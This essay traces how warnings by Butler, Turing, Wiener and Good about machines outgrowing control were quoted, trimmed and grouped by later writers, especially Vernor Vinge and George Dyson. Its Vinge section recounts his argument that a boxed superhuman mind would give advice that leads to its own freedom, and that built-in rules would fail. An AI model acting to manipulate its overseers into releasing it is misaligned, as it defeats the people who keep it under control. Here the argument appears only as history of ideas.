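# How early warnings about machines by Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good were collected and passed between books on AI risk

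## The four early texts and how their authors cited one another

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on the same small set of early quotations, many of which come from four people. Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English novelist who imagined machines evolving as animals do. Alan Turing (1912–1954) was the British mathematician whose work gave the computer its theoretical basis. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War. Between 1863 and 1965 each of them wrote about machines that might outgrow human control, and later authors have put these passages together so often that they now look like one tradition. This grouping of the four as early warners about AI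 is the standard lineage.

Later authors gain by invoking this lineage because it suggests that the fear of machines is older than the computer, and that people close to the first computers shared it. Whether the early texts support this depends on what their authors wrote, for whom, and how much they had read of one another. Many readers know the texts only through a compiler, a later work that gathers quotations from several early authors and becomes a source for others. The originals are very different kinds of document: a letter to a colonial newspaper, three chapters of a satirical novel, a radio talk, an article in a scientific weekly, and a technical monograph largely about the brain.

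### Butler's letter and his novel

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his "Darwin Among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler addressed the piece to the editor and signed it Cellarius, a Latin version of his surname. After praising the mechanical progress of the age, he argues that machines descend from simpler machines much as animals descend from simpler animals, and that people, by tending and improving them, are breeding their own successors. Later writers' favourite line is "the machines are gaining ground upon us". Butler calls for a war to the death against every machine. In 1935 The Press called the piece the most notable of his contributions and described it as an article in the form of a letter.

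Butler soon reworked his 1863 article. Almost a century later, in a letter to the same newspaper titled *Butler and Mesopotamia*, Primrose (1960) repeated Butler's account, from a preface to *Erewhon*, that the article was the first part of the book to be written. A second article on machines followed shortly afterwards, but Butler had kept no copy and could not remember its date.

*Erewhon* (1872) is a satire on Victorian England, set in a hidden country whose people have given up machinery. The narrator arrives with a watch, which, according to Sci Phi Journal, provokes fear and anger and may bring him before a court. He learns why from an old treatise called "The Book of the Machines", and his account of it fills chapters 23 to 25. Its writer argues that machines will go on developing until they dominate the people who serve them. The Erewhonians believed him and destroyed their modern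 machinery, so no machine in the story ever takes control, as *Intelligent Machinery Revisited* in The Creativity Post points out. Butler made this prediction twice, once under a pseudonym and once through the imaginary scholar who wrote the treatise.

### Turing on the radio

Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a guest talk on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made at its Manchester studio. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel then discussed it. The regular panellists included Max Newman, professor of mathematics at Manchester, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Newman and Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. If the regulars were there that evening, Turing was speaking to Manchester academics who knew him as well as to the radio audience.

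*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) prints the passage with the lines that lead up to it, which matter for the tone. Turing asks his listeners to suppose, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines are possible. He predicts opposition from intellectuals who fear for their jobs, but thinks they are probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and ends the sentence by referring to Butler's *Erewhon* for how this would happen, so his most famous remark on the subject cites Butler. Gonçalves reads such remarks as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who guard their standing.

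Turing had cited Butler in print a year earlier. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper in the philosophical journal *Mind* in which Turing proposed the imitation game (now called the Turing test), ends with a bibliography of nine works. *Erewhon* is listed first. The entry numbers the three chapters of "The Book of the Machines" correctly but dates the novel to 1865, seven years before it came out.

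Turing also gave a BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on the Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do, and imagined people keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. That passage, which has been quoted on its own, does not refer to Butler.

### Wiener in *Science*

Wiener gave *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) as a lecture to fellow scientists in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, before its Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare. *Science*, the association's weekly, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960. The article is four pages long and has no reference list.

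Much of Wiener's paper concerns draughts. He reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, programs that learn from past games could surprise and beat the person who had programmed them. He then warns that machines may act so fast that people understand what they are doing only when it is too late to criticise it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might ruin its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener compares such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally, and concludes that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

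Wiener gives this advice for cases where we use a machine that acts so quickly and irrevocably that we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it. Someone who reads only the part about purposes will think he is writing about the choice of goals, and will miss that he means goals nobody can correct in time.

### Good's monograph

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a technical series. Its opening sentence is unusual for a warning: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thinks we need to understand the brain better to design such a machine, and he offers a "subassembly" theory of it, which modifies the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of nerve cells come to work together as units. Most of the fifty-odd pages deal with recall,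 information retrieval, meaning and these assemblies of cells. The passage that made the work famous is in a short early section on the value of ultraintelligent machines.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind, in what Good calls an intelligence explosion. He concludes that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He immediately adds the docility proviso, the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

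Good's first listeners were specialists too. The monograph grew out of talks at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963, according to a footnote by Good that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

### What the four knew of one another

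Good knew Turing personally before he cited him in print. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread Good's passage, describes Good in that book (text on Bookmate) as chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good's short 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, opens with a discussion of Turing's 1950 *Mind* paper. Good credits the paper with disposing of many philosophical objections and probably with provoking some of the early work on learning machines.

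The same essay contains an earlier form of Good's intelligence explosion. Good suggests building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then educating it and asking it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He guessed that an "explosive development in science" would follow in 1978. For the word "explosive" he cites his own earlier writing in a 1951 statistical journal and a 1959 IBM report. He credits Turing with asking whether machines can think, but not with the idea that thinking machines would surpass us, though Turing had said in a 1951 radio talk that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good cites a different text by Turing and may not have known about the talk.

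Wiener mentions Butler but not Turing. Near the beginning, he complains that people have "flatly contradicted" Butler's early prediction of machines taking over the control of mankind. Later, in a passage on slavery, he says that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines grow more capable. He gives no title either time, so it is unclear from the article whether he had the letter or the novel in mind. The article is only four pages, adapted from a lecture, and has no references, so the omission of Turing is not good evidence that Wiener was unaware of his work.

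Neither Turing nor Good cites Wiener. *Cybernetics* had been out for about two years when Turing published the *Mind* paper, but it is missing from the bibliography. Good's 1962 essay has more than a dozen notes, some of them on quite obscure items, but none mentions Wiener; the closest is a Polish article with cybernetics in its title. The essay does not mention Butler either. In the famous passage of 1965, Good names no predecessor. Three numbered references follow his sentence on the intelligence explosion, so he knew of some related work, but he also remarks that it is curious how seldom anyone makes the point outside science fiction, which suggests that he did not see himself as joining a line of warners.

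Turing and Wiener both drew on Butler, and Good drew on Turing, but none of these texts links all four authors. Turing, Wiener and Good were each answering people who held that a machine can do only what its makers tell it to do. Turing called this view Lady Lovelace's objection, after the Victorian writer on Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine, and replied that machines often surprised him. Wiener attributed it to the man in the street, who thinks that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". Good heard it at symposia on computing and called it a cliché that had begun to wear thin. All three had to rebut this belief before they could raise the question of control, since nobody worries about losing control of a machine that cannot depart from its instructions. Much of the resemblance between their passages can therefore be explained without assuming that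 they borrowed from one another.

### Clipped, joined and second-hand quotations

Later writers did borrow, and they changed what they borrowed. As an invented example, suppose that a harbour engineer named Ellis Marsh writes a report in 1911. On page 2 he says, "The new crane will empty a ship in a day, provided that a rested crew works it." On page 9 he says of the old crane, "I should not care to stand beneath it."

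A historian quotes Marsh as promising that "the new crane will empty a ship in a day". This is a clipped quotation, meaning that somebody has cut a condition, a reference or a qualifying sentence. Every word is Marsh's, but he never made that promise. A journalist goes further and prints: "The new crane will empty a ship in a day. I should not care to stand beneath it." This is a joined quotation, which runs together passages from different places, with or without an ellipsis between them. An ellipsis would not help much here, because "it" now refers to the new crane, so Marsh appears to express a fear that he never expressed.

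Then a student copies the journalist's version into an essay and gives the source as "Marsh, 1911". This is a secondary citation, which means quoting or citing an original through a later work without having read the original. Usually nobody can tell. But if the journalist had misprinted the year as 1917 and the student had copied the error, it would reveal her source. Textual critics call this kind of copying mistake an indicative error, because its reappearance shows that one writer took the text from another.

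Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, joins separate parts of Turing's Third Programme talk, much as the journalist did. The lecture quotes Turing as moving directly from the thought that we should feel "greatly humbled" to "This new danger is certainly something which can give us anxiety", a sentence Turing did not say. In the wording that Gonçalves prints, several sentences about pigs and rats come between the two thoughts. Turing then says that the new danger is much closer than being overtaken by those animals, that if it comes at all it will almost certainly come within the next millennium, and that it is "remote but not astronomically remote", before he mentions anxiety. Wilks marks no omission. The worry is Turing's, but the quotation leaves out his time scale, which ran to a thousand years.

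Some writers openly quote the early texts at second hand. A course page at Roanoke College quotes Good and says that the words come from a book by James Barrat. The Rough Type blogger says he had long known Butler's letter mainly through the quotations in George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines*, and then posts the whole letter, though he dates it 1865. In *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, an entry on a history website, John Osborne cites three pages of Dyson's book rather than the newspaper that printed the letter. He gives the title as "Darwin Amongst the Machines" and has the machines "gaining ground on us every day", both of which are close to Butler's wording but not exact. The entry alone does not show where the changes were introduced.

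In his 1950 paper, Turing discusses the saying that a machine "can only do what we know how to order it to do", and in a footnote he asks the reader to compare Lady Lovelace's own statement, which lacks the word "only". His bibliography lists both her notes from the 1840s and a then-recent book by the physicist Douglas Hartree that quotes the same statement, so the list alone doesn't show which of the two he copied from.

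### The later works, 1993 to 2019

The books, essays and lectures through which present-day readers mostly know the four passages came out in this order:

- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes Good in an essay on the singularity, his name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable by present models.
- 1995: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig publish the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which becomes the field's standard textbook.
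- 1997: George Dyson, a historian of technology, borrows the title of Butler's letter for *Darwin Among the Machines*.
- 2000: Bill Joy, a computer scientist, reprints in *Wired* magazine a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", that he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, which the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, later cites alongside Good and Vinge.
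- 2010: David Chalmers, a philosopher, turns Good's reasoning into a formal argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis".
- 2013: James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, names *Our Final Invention* after Good's phrase and remarks, in an extract on Gizmodo, that discussions of AI and the singularity rarely leave the passage out.
- 2014: Bostrom introduces the same passage in *Superintelligence* as "oft-quoted".
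- 2019: Wilks opens his Gresham lecture with Good and Turing, and Russell takes up all four authors in *Human Compatible*.

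## The first groupings, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

By 1960 Turing and Wiener had each referred their audiences to Butler, but nobody had yet grouped all four writers together. If anyone did so before 1993, it was most likely in one of the books on machines and the future that appeared from the early 1960s onwards.

### Partial groupings before 1993

An early candidate for the first grouping of these warnings is Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Clarke began as essays for *Playboy* in 1961 and revised for later editions. In the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", he warns that even machines less intelligent than people "might escape from our control by sheer speed of operation". Wiener had made the same argument in *Science* in 1960, and Clarke begins his sentence with "In other words", which marks it as a restatement. The first edition cannot have included Good's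 famous passage, because Good had not yet finished a draft of his monograph.

Clarke did collect quotations, but his purpose was to show that sceptics underestimate technology. His opening chapter, which Arsov (2025) transcribes at length in *Quotes*, quotes experts who declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it. The astronomer Simon Newcomb ruled out practical flying machines at about the time the Wright brothers were building one. A. W. Bickerton, a professor, called shooting at the moon a "foolish idea" in 1926. Clarke also thought that almost all reliable prophets would turn out to be readers or writers of science fiction, a view that Vinge came close to sharing.

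In a piece for Caltech's magazine, Clarke wrote that either contact with intelligent extraterrestrials or the arrival of "ultra-intelligent machines" would make any discussion of the future meaningless. He thought the machines would probably arrive by 2001. The term is Good's with a hyphen added, and the claim that such machines would make discussing the future meaningless is close to what Vinge later meant by the singularity.

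In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gathered many more authors as he traced the idea of technology out of control through political thought. His index includes Jacques Ellul, Karl Marx, Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse. Wiener has one entry, for two pages on *Cybernetics* in a discussion of whether scientific discoveries are inevitable and what responsibility scientists bear for them. The same discussion covers the nuclear scientists Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* takes up about a dozen pages and artificial intelligence two. Winner was collecting worries about technology as a whole, and because Turing and Good have no entries, his book cannot be the origin of the standard lineage.

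Time's *The Mind in the Machine*, an essay apparently from the early 1980s, begins with a factory robot that had killed a man in Japan the year before. It then discusses Butler's *Erewhon* and science-fiction writers "from Capek to Asimov". This places Butler, a satirical novelist, first in a line of imaginative writers that includes none of the scientists.

An earlier grouping may still turn up in three other books: Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI; Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), on the coming effects of the microprocessor; and *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. A search found no passages showing which of Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good these books name.

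### What Vinge argued

Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute on 30 and 31 March of that year. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He had already written about the singularity in a column for *Omni* in January 1983 and in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986).

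Vinge describes four ways in which this might happen. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gives dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

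Vinge then argues, much as Good had, that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones, on a shorter and shorter time scale. He compares the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can test possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people about as far behind as people left the animals. He writes that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

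Vinge thinks competition would make a ban on advances in automation useless, since whoever forbids them only ensures that somebody else gets them. He also rejects a proposal by Eric Drexler, the advocate of nanotechnology, to confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thought would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and the prisoner would eventually come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge doesn't think building rules into the machine would work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competitors would prefer the more capable machine.

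Vinge allows that the singularity may never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds, and some participants at a 1992 workshop thought that the largest computers might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In notes he added in 2003, Vinge says he had left out the strongest objection, that people might build the hardware and still fail to write software that makes use of it. He proposes a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If so, every tenfold gain in hardware would bring the same small improvement in software, and there would be no runaway growth.

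### Von Neumann through Ulam, and Good

Between the definition and these arguments, Vinge collects earlier predictions of the event. The only one he gives from the 1950s is from the mathematician John von Neumann, and he takes it from a tribute by Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend. The tribute appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge quotes the sentence and notes that Ulam was paraphrasing.

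This secondary citation is unusual because the original was a conversation, which nobody can check. The wording is Ulam's, so we cannot tell whether von Neumann said "singularity" or Ulam supplied it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither approaches a limit nor tends to infinity. Vinge distinguishes between the two men when he introduces the quotation, but immediately afterwards he writes that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity". In the reference list of a talk for a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) notes in the entry for Ulam's tribute that von Neumann uses the term, and no longer mentions the paraphrase.

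Vinge thinks von Neumann was speaking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considers essential to the Singularity. Without it, he says, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. Ulam's sentence supports this reading, since it mentions neither computers nor intelligence. A writer who relies on Vinge to count von Neumann among those who gave early warnings about AI therefore contradicts Vinge's own reading.

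For the 1960s, Vinge quotes Good, from the definition of the ultraintelligent machine to the condition that it be docile. After a line of dots, he adds a sentence from elsewhere in the monograph, in which Good expects such a machine to be built within the twentieth century. Vinge credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway" but thinks he stopped short of the worst of what would follow from it. In Vinge's view, such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

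Vinge doubts that anything so far above us would stay docile, so his criticism applies to Good's proviso, although Vinge does not say so. He is a little unfair to Good. He calls Drexler's plan for confinement Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", which suggests that Good had offered none, but the passage Vinge quotes includes Good's own note of caution.

### The thirty sources

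The essay ends with thirty annotated sources, which the technology news site The Decoder reproduces in its reprint of *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Nine are science-fiction novels or short stories, and three are Vinge's own work. Apart from Ulam's tribute and one novel from the 1930s, all the dated entries come from 1962 or later.

Vinge writes that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and he cites four sources: a story he published in 1966, his *Omni* column, Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", and *The End of Man?*, a pseudonymous novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén about a world run by computers. The first two are Vinge's own work, so only the other two show other people coming to see the danger. He argues that writers of "hard" science fiction felt it first, because they try to work out what technology will do and found that they could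 no longer see past a certain point.

The 1930s novel is Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, which Vinge uses as a contrast because it comes from a time when writers could still set such fantasies millions of years in the future. Vinge's entry for the book lists a 1961 paperback and adds that, judging by the foreword, it was probably written before 1937. The novel was published in 1937, so Vinge seems to have worked out the date from the copy he had.

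Vinge's essay doesn't mention Butler, Turing or Wiener. Turing is the most surprising omission, because Vinge discusses whether machines can think and, as a computer scientist, almost certainly knew the *Mind* paper. He cites Searle and Penrose on that question instead. He comes closest to Butler by accident, when he argues that laws would not stop the singularity and cites a fictional ban on "a machine in the form of the mind of man" from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Herbert's commandment refers to the likeness of a man's mind, so Vinge was probably quoting from memory. In the novel the ban follows a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that many readers take as a reference to the author of *Erewhon*, but Vinge doesn't mention the revolt.

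One entry in Vinge's reference list has no source. In a passage on how superhuman beings might treat people, Vinge credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He finds the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends do not believe it because the payoff is so hard to state in terms of game theory. The entry begins with "Help!" and asks readers for the source, because Vinge clearly remembers hearing of the rule in the 1960s but cannot find where Good published it. Enquiries on the internet had turned up only related writing, such as a 1980 magazine article by G. Harry Stine on how to get along with extraterrestrials. A thirty-year-old memory is weak evidence that Good put the rule in those words, or that the rule was his, but Vinge makes clear that he is relying on memory.

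### The symposium text and the magazine text

Later in 1993 Vinge published a shorter version in *Whole Earth Review* (pages 88 to 95). Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, was guest-editing an issue of the magazine and had asked Vinge for something on the singularity. Brand writes in his introduction to *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Vinge had just given the symposium paper and sent him a revised copy. Brand could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

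The shorter magazine version is more confident. In the symposium paper Vinge writes, "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change", while in the magazine he says simply that we are on the edge of it. He also cut "I think" from "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity". He removed the mention of *Dune*, the remark about Good's machine with a dose of caution, and both references to the Meta-Golden Rule, which near the end of the paper he had called a glimmering of the ethics that might suit the new era. He kept the von Neumann and Good quotations and his verdicts on them.

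Vinge also rearranged the sources for the magazine version, which has twelve numbered references tied to points in the text and eighteen more under the heading "Other Sources". The total is still thirty, because he dropped the plea for the Meta-Golden Rule and added a robot story by Isaac Asimov, even though he had cut his mention of Asimov's Laws from the essay. Ulam and Good are the first two numbered references. Alfvén, Bear and Stapledon are in the second list, and the sentence about recognition spreading no longer has a reference. A magazine reader who followed the notes to find out who had anticipated Vinge would have found von Neumann and Good.

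### How the essay travelled

The notice on the symposium text of Vinge's essay allows anyone to copy, translate and distribute it in any medium, provided that they reproduce all of it and keep the notice. The magazine version also requires the whole text, but permits only noncommercial use. Anyone who followed these terms therefore passed on Good's words together with Vinge's objections. The notices don't reliably show which version a copy contains. For example, a copy of Vinge (1993) on a Thai university's website has the symposium abstract but the noncommercial notice.

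The shorter version also reached Moravec's readers. A copy of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) sits among the web pages for one of Moravec's books, on a robotics server at Carnegie Mellon, so Moravec also distributed what Vinge had compiled. Vinge had relied on *Mind Children* for its figures, citing Moravec's chart of hardware progress and his estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.

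The Carnegie Mellon copy has stray spaces in the middle of three words ("predic ted", "nat ure" and "mi ght"), and so does the copy with Brand's introduction on a Hungarian site. These shared errors indicate that the copies are related, since two typists would be unlikely to split the same words at the same letters. But the Carnegie Mellon copy lacks Brand's introduction, and the Hungarian one has a differently worded note about the symposium, so the simplest explanation is that both descend from an earlier electronic file of the magazine text.

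In September 1998, members of the Extropians, an email list for people enthusiastic about transforming humanity through technology, debated the essay for about two weeks. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves fifteen of the messages. Hal Finney asked whether people could understand posthumans at all, and Vinge wrote two of the selected replies himself. Other contributors included the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Damien Broderick also took part, and *Excerpts from The Spike*, from his book on accelerating technology, retells Vinge's answer to Penrose.

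As Vinge's idea spread, it narrowed to machine intelligence. When the *New York Times* profiled him in 2001, mindpixel summed up his singularity in *Vinge and the Singularity*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, as the moment when "machines suddenly exceed human intelligence". Ray Kurzweil's website carries Vinge's essay under the title *What is the Singularity?*, with a note describing it as an argument about superhuman artificial intelligence. But AI was only one of the four routes. Much of the second half of the essay is about intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for raising human ability through networks and closer links with computers. He thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Readers who knew the essay mainly for Good's passage would naturally have taken it to be about machines.

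Under intelligence amplification, Vinge recommended letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Ten years later he found that Good's monograph had already proposed such teams as an interim step, and that Good had even thought of shuffling the starting positions of the chess pieces. Vinge describes this in notes from 2003, printed with *Technological Singularity* in *The Transhumanist Reader* (Vinge 2013). He says that he took "a close look" at Good's paper while preparing the notes and found it even more insightful than the passage he had quoted. So in 1993 Vinge either had not read the whole monograph or had forgotten most of it. In the 2003 version he also marked a place where his quotation skips Good's references to three earlier papers, and he restored the Meta-Golden Rule, still without a source.

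In a 2005 talk, twelve years after his essay, Vinge names only Good and Alfvén in connection with the possibility that AI research succeeds. His references include newer books by Kurzweil, Moravec and the astronomer Martin Rees, but nothing by Butler, Turing or Wiener, although Dyson had by then published a book under Butler's title. Vinge had linked Good with von Neumann and science fiction, but he did not help connect Good with Butler, Turing and Wiener. Beside the entry for Good's monograph, he thanks Robert Bradbury and gives a web address where it appeared to be online, so readers who knew only the passage Vinge had quoted could now look up the rest.

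## George Dyson's Darwin Among the Machines (1997)

Vinge had discussed Good but not Butler. Four years later, George Dyson brought Butler back in *Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence*. Dyson was not an academic. His parents were the physicist Freeman Dyson and the logician Verena Huber-Dyson, and he grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann built an early computer. He never finished high school, lived for a time in a treehouse, and became a kayak designer. Jonathan Weber reports in his Los Angeles Times review, *Evolutionary Idea*, that Dyson did all his research in a small library in Washington state, using inter-library loan, and interviewed nobody.

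### From Hobbes to von Neumann

The book opens with Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher whose *Leviathan* (1651) compares the state to a giant artificial man. Dyson takes the comparison almost literally. As Weber explains it, the collective is an intelligent being in its own right, distinct from its members. Hobbes also thought of reasoning as a kind of calculation, so Dyson can begin both his history of evolution and his history of computing with him.

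The evolutionary history goes through Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, who traced life back to "one living filament", and then Butler, who extended evolution to machines and later argued that a species as a whole has a kind of intelligence. The history of computing goes through Leibniz, who in about 1679 imagined a binary calculator in which marbles drop through open holes but not closed ones, then the logicians George Boole and Kurt Gödel, and ends with Turing and von Neumann. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a speech at Wake Forest University, Dyson (2000) said he had counted 86 mathematicians in his book's index.

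In passages that readers have copied onto Goodreads' *Darwin Among the Machines Quotes*, Dyson describes Turing as outspoken about thinking machines and von Neumann as reticent. He says von Neumann rarely discussed artificial intelligence and became more interested in whether machines could reproduce than in whether they could think. This supports Vinge's doubt that von Neumann had superhuman intellect in mind when he talked to Ulam about a singularity.

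*Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of [Artificial] Life* (Dyson, 1997), an extract on the website Edge, describes how the Italian-Norwegian mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli tested theories of evolution in 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He set up a ring of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number, and chose the starting numbers by drawing from a shuffled deck of cards. Rules determined where each number would go in the next generation, and a number could reproduce only when different numbers were present. Groups of numbers began to reproduce together, cross with other groups, and repair themselves when he removed digits at random. Parasites took over the early runs until he limited how often they could reproduce.

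In later experiments Barricelli linked reproduction to success at Tac-Tix, a simple board game. In 1963, on a much larger computer in Manchester, his numbers briefly played better than a complete beginner and then stopped improving. Barricelli warned against attributing too many properties of living things to them. Dyson repeats the warning, but he also finds a "Butler-ish air" in Barricelli's statements and asks whether the two men's predictions are coming true. By then Dyson has moved from Barricelli's 512 cells to the software of the 1990s, which people copy between computers across the world.

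### One intelligence made of many

Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quotes Dyson's claim that "all intelligence is collective." A single neuron is not intelligent, but a brain is, and the same may be true of billions of microprocessors and the people who use them. Dyson thinks a global intelligence of this kind is emerging through computer networks. He relies on symbiogenesis, the theory that complex living things arose when simpler ones joined together. He compares this to writing a book, which is far more likely to result from combining words into sentences, and sentences into paragraphs, than from trying letters at random.

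In Dyson's account, people are part of the Net's intelligence. He told Salon that the Net "wouldn't function for a minute" without the people sitting at their desks. Good's ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, would leave people behind.

Dyson raises the objection that software is unlike living things because engineers design it and it does not reproduce on its own in an impartial environment. He replies that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA, which also needs a host to copy it, so a program's dependence on a host strengthens the analogy. This answers the point about hosts, but it does less to show that programs vary and compete as genes do, since companies decide what to write and sell. It also doesn't show that the network as a whole is intelligent.

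Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, makes a similar complaint in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, where he calls the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". He points out that each chapter is mostly history and ends with a short reflection on evolution and intelligence, which explains the title better than the history does. He concludes that Dyson tells the history for the sake of the thesis. Suber finds the thesis plausible but too thinly supported, though he allows that nobody may yet be able to argue it in detail.

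Salon's reviewer called the book "as much a work of history as of speculation" and thought Dyson was wise to concentrate on first steps. Dyson described the book to Salon as "a catalog of beginnings". In 2000 he said that his publishers had wanted the subtitle "The Future of Global Intelligence" and that he had refused because he had written a history book.

Suber's description fits the book better, partly because Dyson said in the same speech that he looks for people who "predicted the present", since they may also have seen a little further ahead. This is a reasonable way to find interesting writers, but it selects them by hindsight. A historian who keeps only the guesses that came true will always end up with a list of writers who seem prophetic. Later writers who took their early authors from Dyson also inherited the results of this selection.

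### Nature and the machines

In his best-known line, Dyson pictures human beings, nature and machines as three players at a table. He says he is firmly on nature's side, but "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". Sasaki (2009) quotes the line in a review and finds Dyson refreshingly neither utopian nor dystopian about AI. In the book, the line follows from the claim that machines evolve by the same processes as living things, so nature has no reason to prefer either. Quoted alone, it sounds like a warning that people are about to lose.

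Dyson acknowledges a threat. He told Salon that the arrival of multicellular life was "the end of freedom" for single-celled organisms, that people are at that stage now, and that whether this is good or bad depends on how you look at it. In 2000 he said the real danger was that people might become less intelligent as life became too easy. He also worried that large textbook publishers would move in and make everything students see on their computers the same, a very different concern from machines taking control. Suber notes that Dyson gives no attention to the stand-alone artificial intelligence of the usual debates. Dyson therefore hardly addresses the question that occupied Good and Vinge, how to control a machine cleverer than its makers.

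The book's publicity was more alarming. The jacket describes an "occasionally frightening" view of the evolution of mind, and a newsletter notice that reached the Extropians list on 24 June 1997 advertises a prediction of the World Wide Web's "ultimate challenge to human civilization". Members of that list debated Vinge's essay the following year, so they could have come across Butler through Dyson and Good through Vinge, although the notice does not show that any of them read the book.

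### Which Butler Dyson used

The jacket says that the book derives "both its title and its outlook" from Butler's 1863 letter, and John Brockman says the same in his introduction to the extract on Edge. Both add that Butler predicted nature's intelligence would resurface and claim our machines as her own. This is an odd summary of a letter in which machines enslave people and the writer calls for war on all of them. According to Salon, from Dyson's perspective Butler misses the point, because people and machines could be partners.

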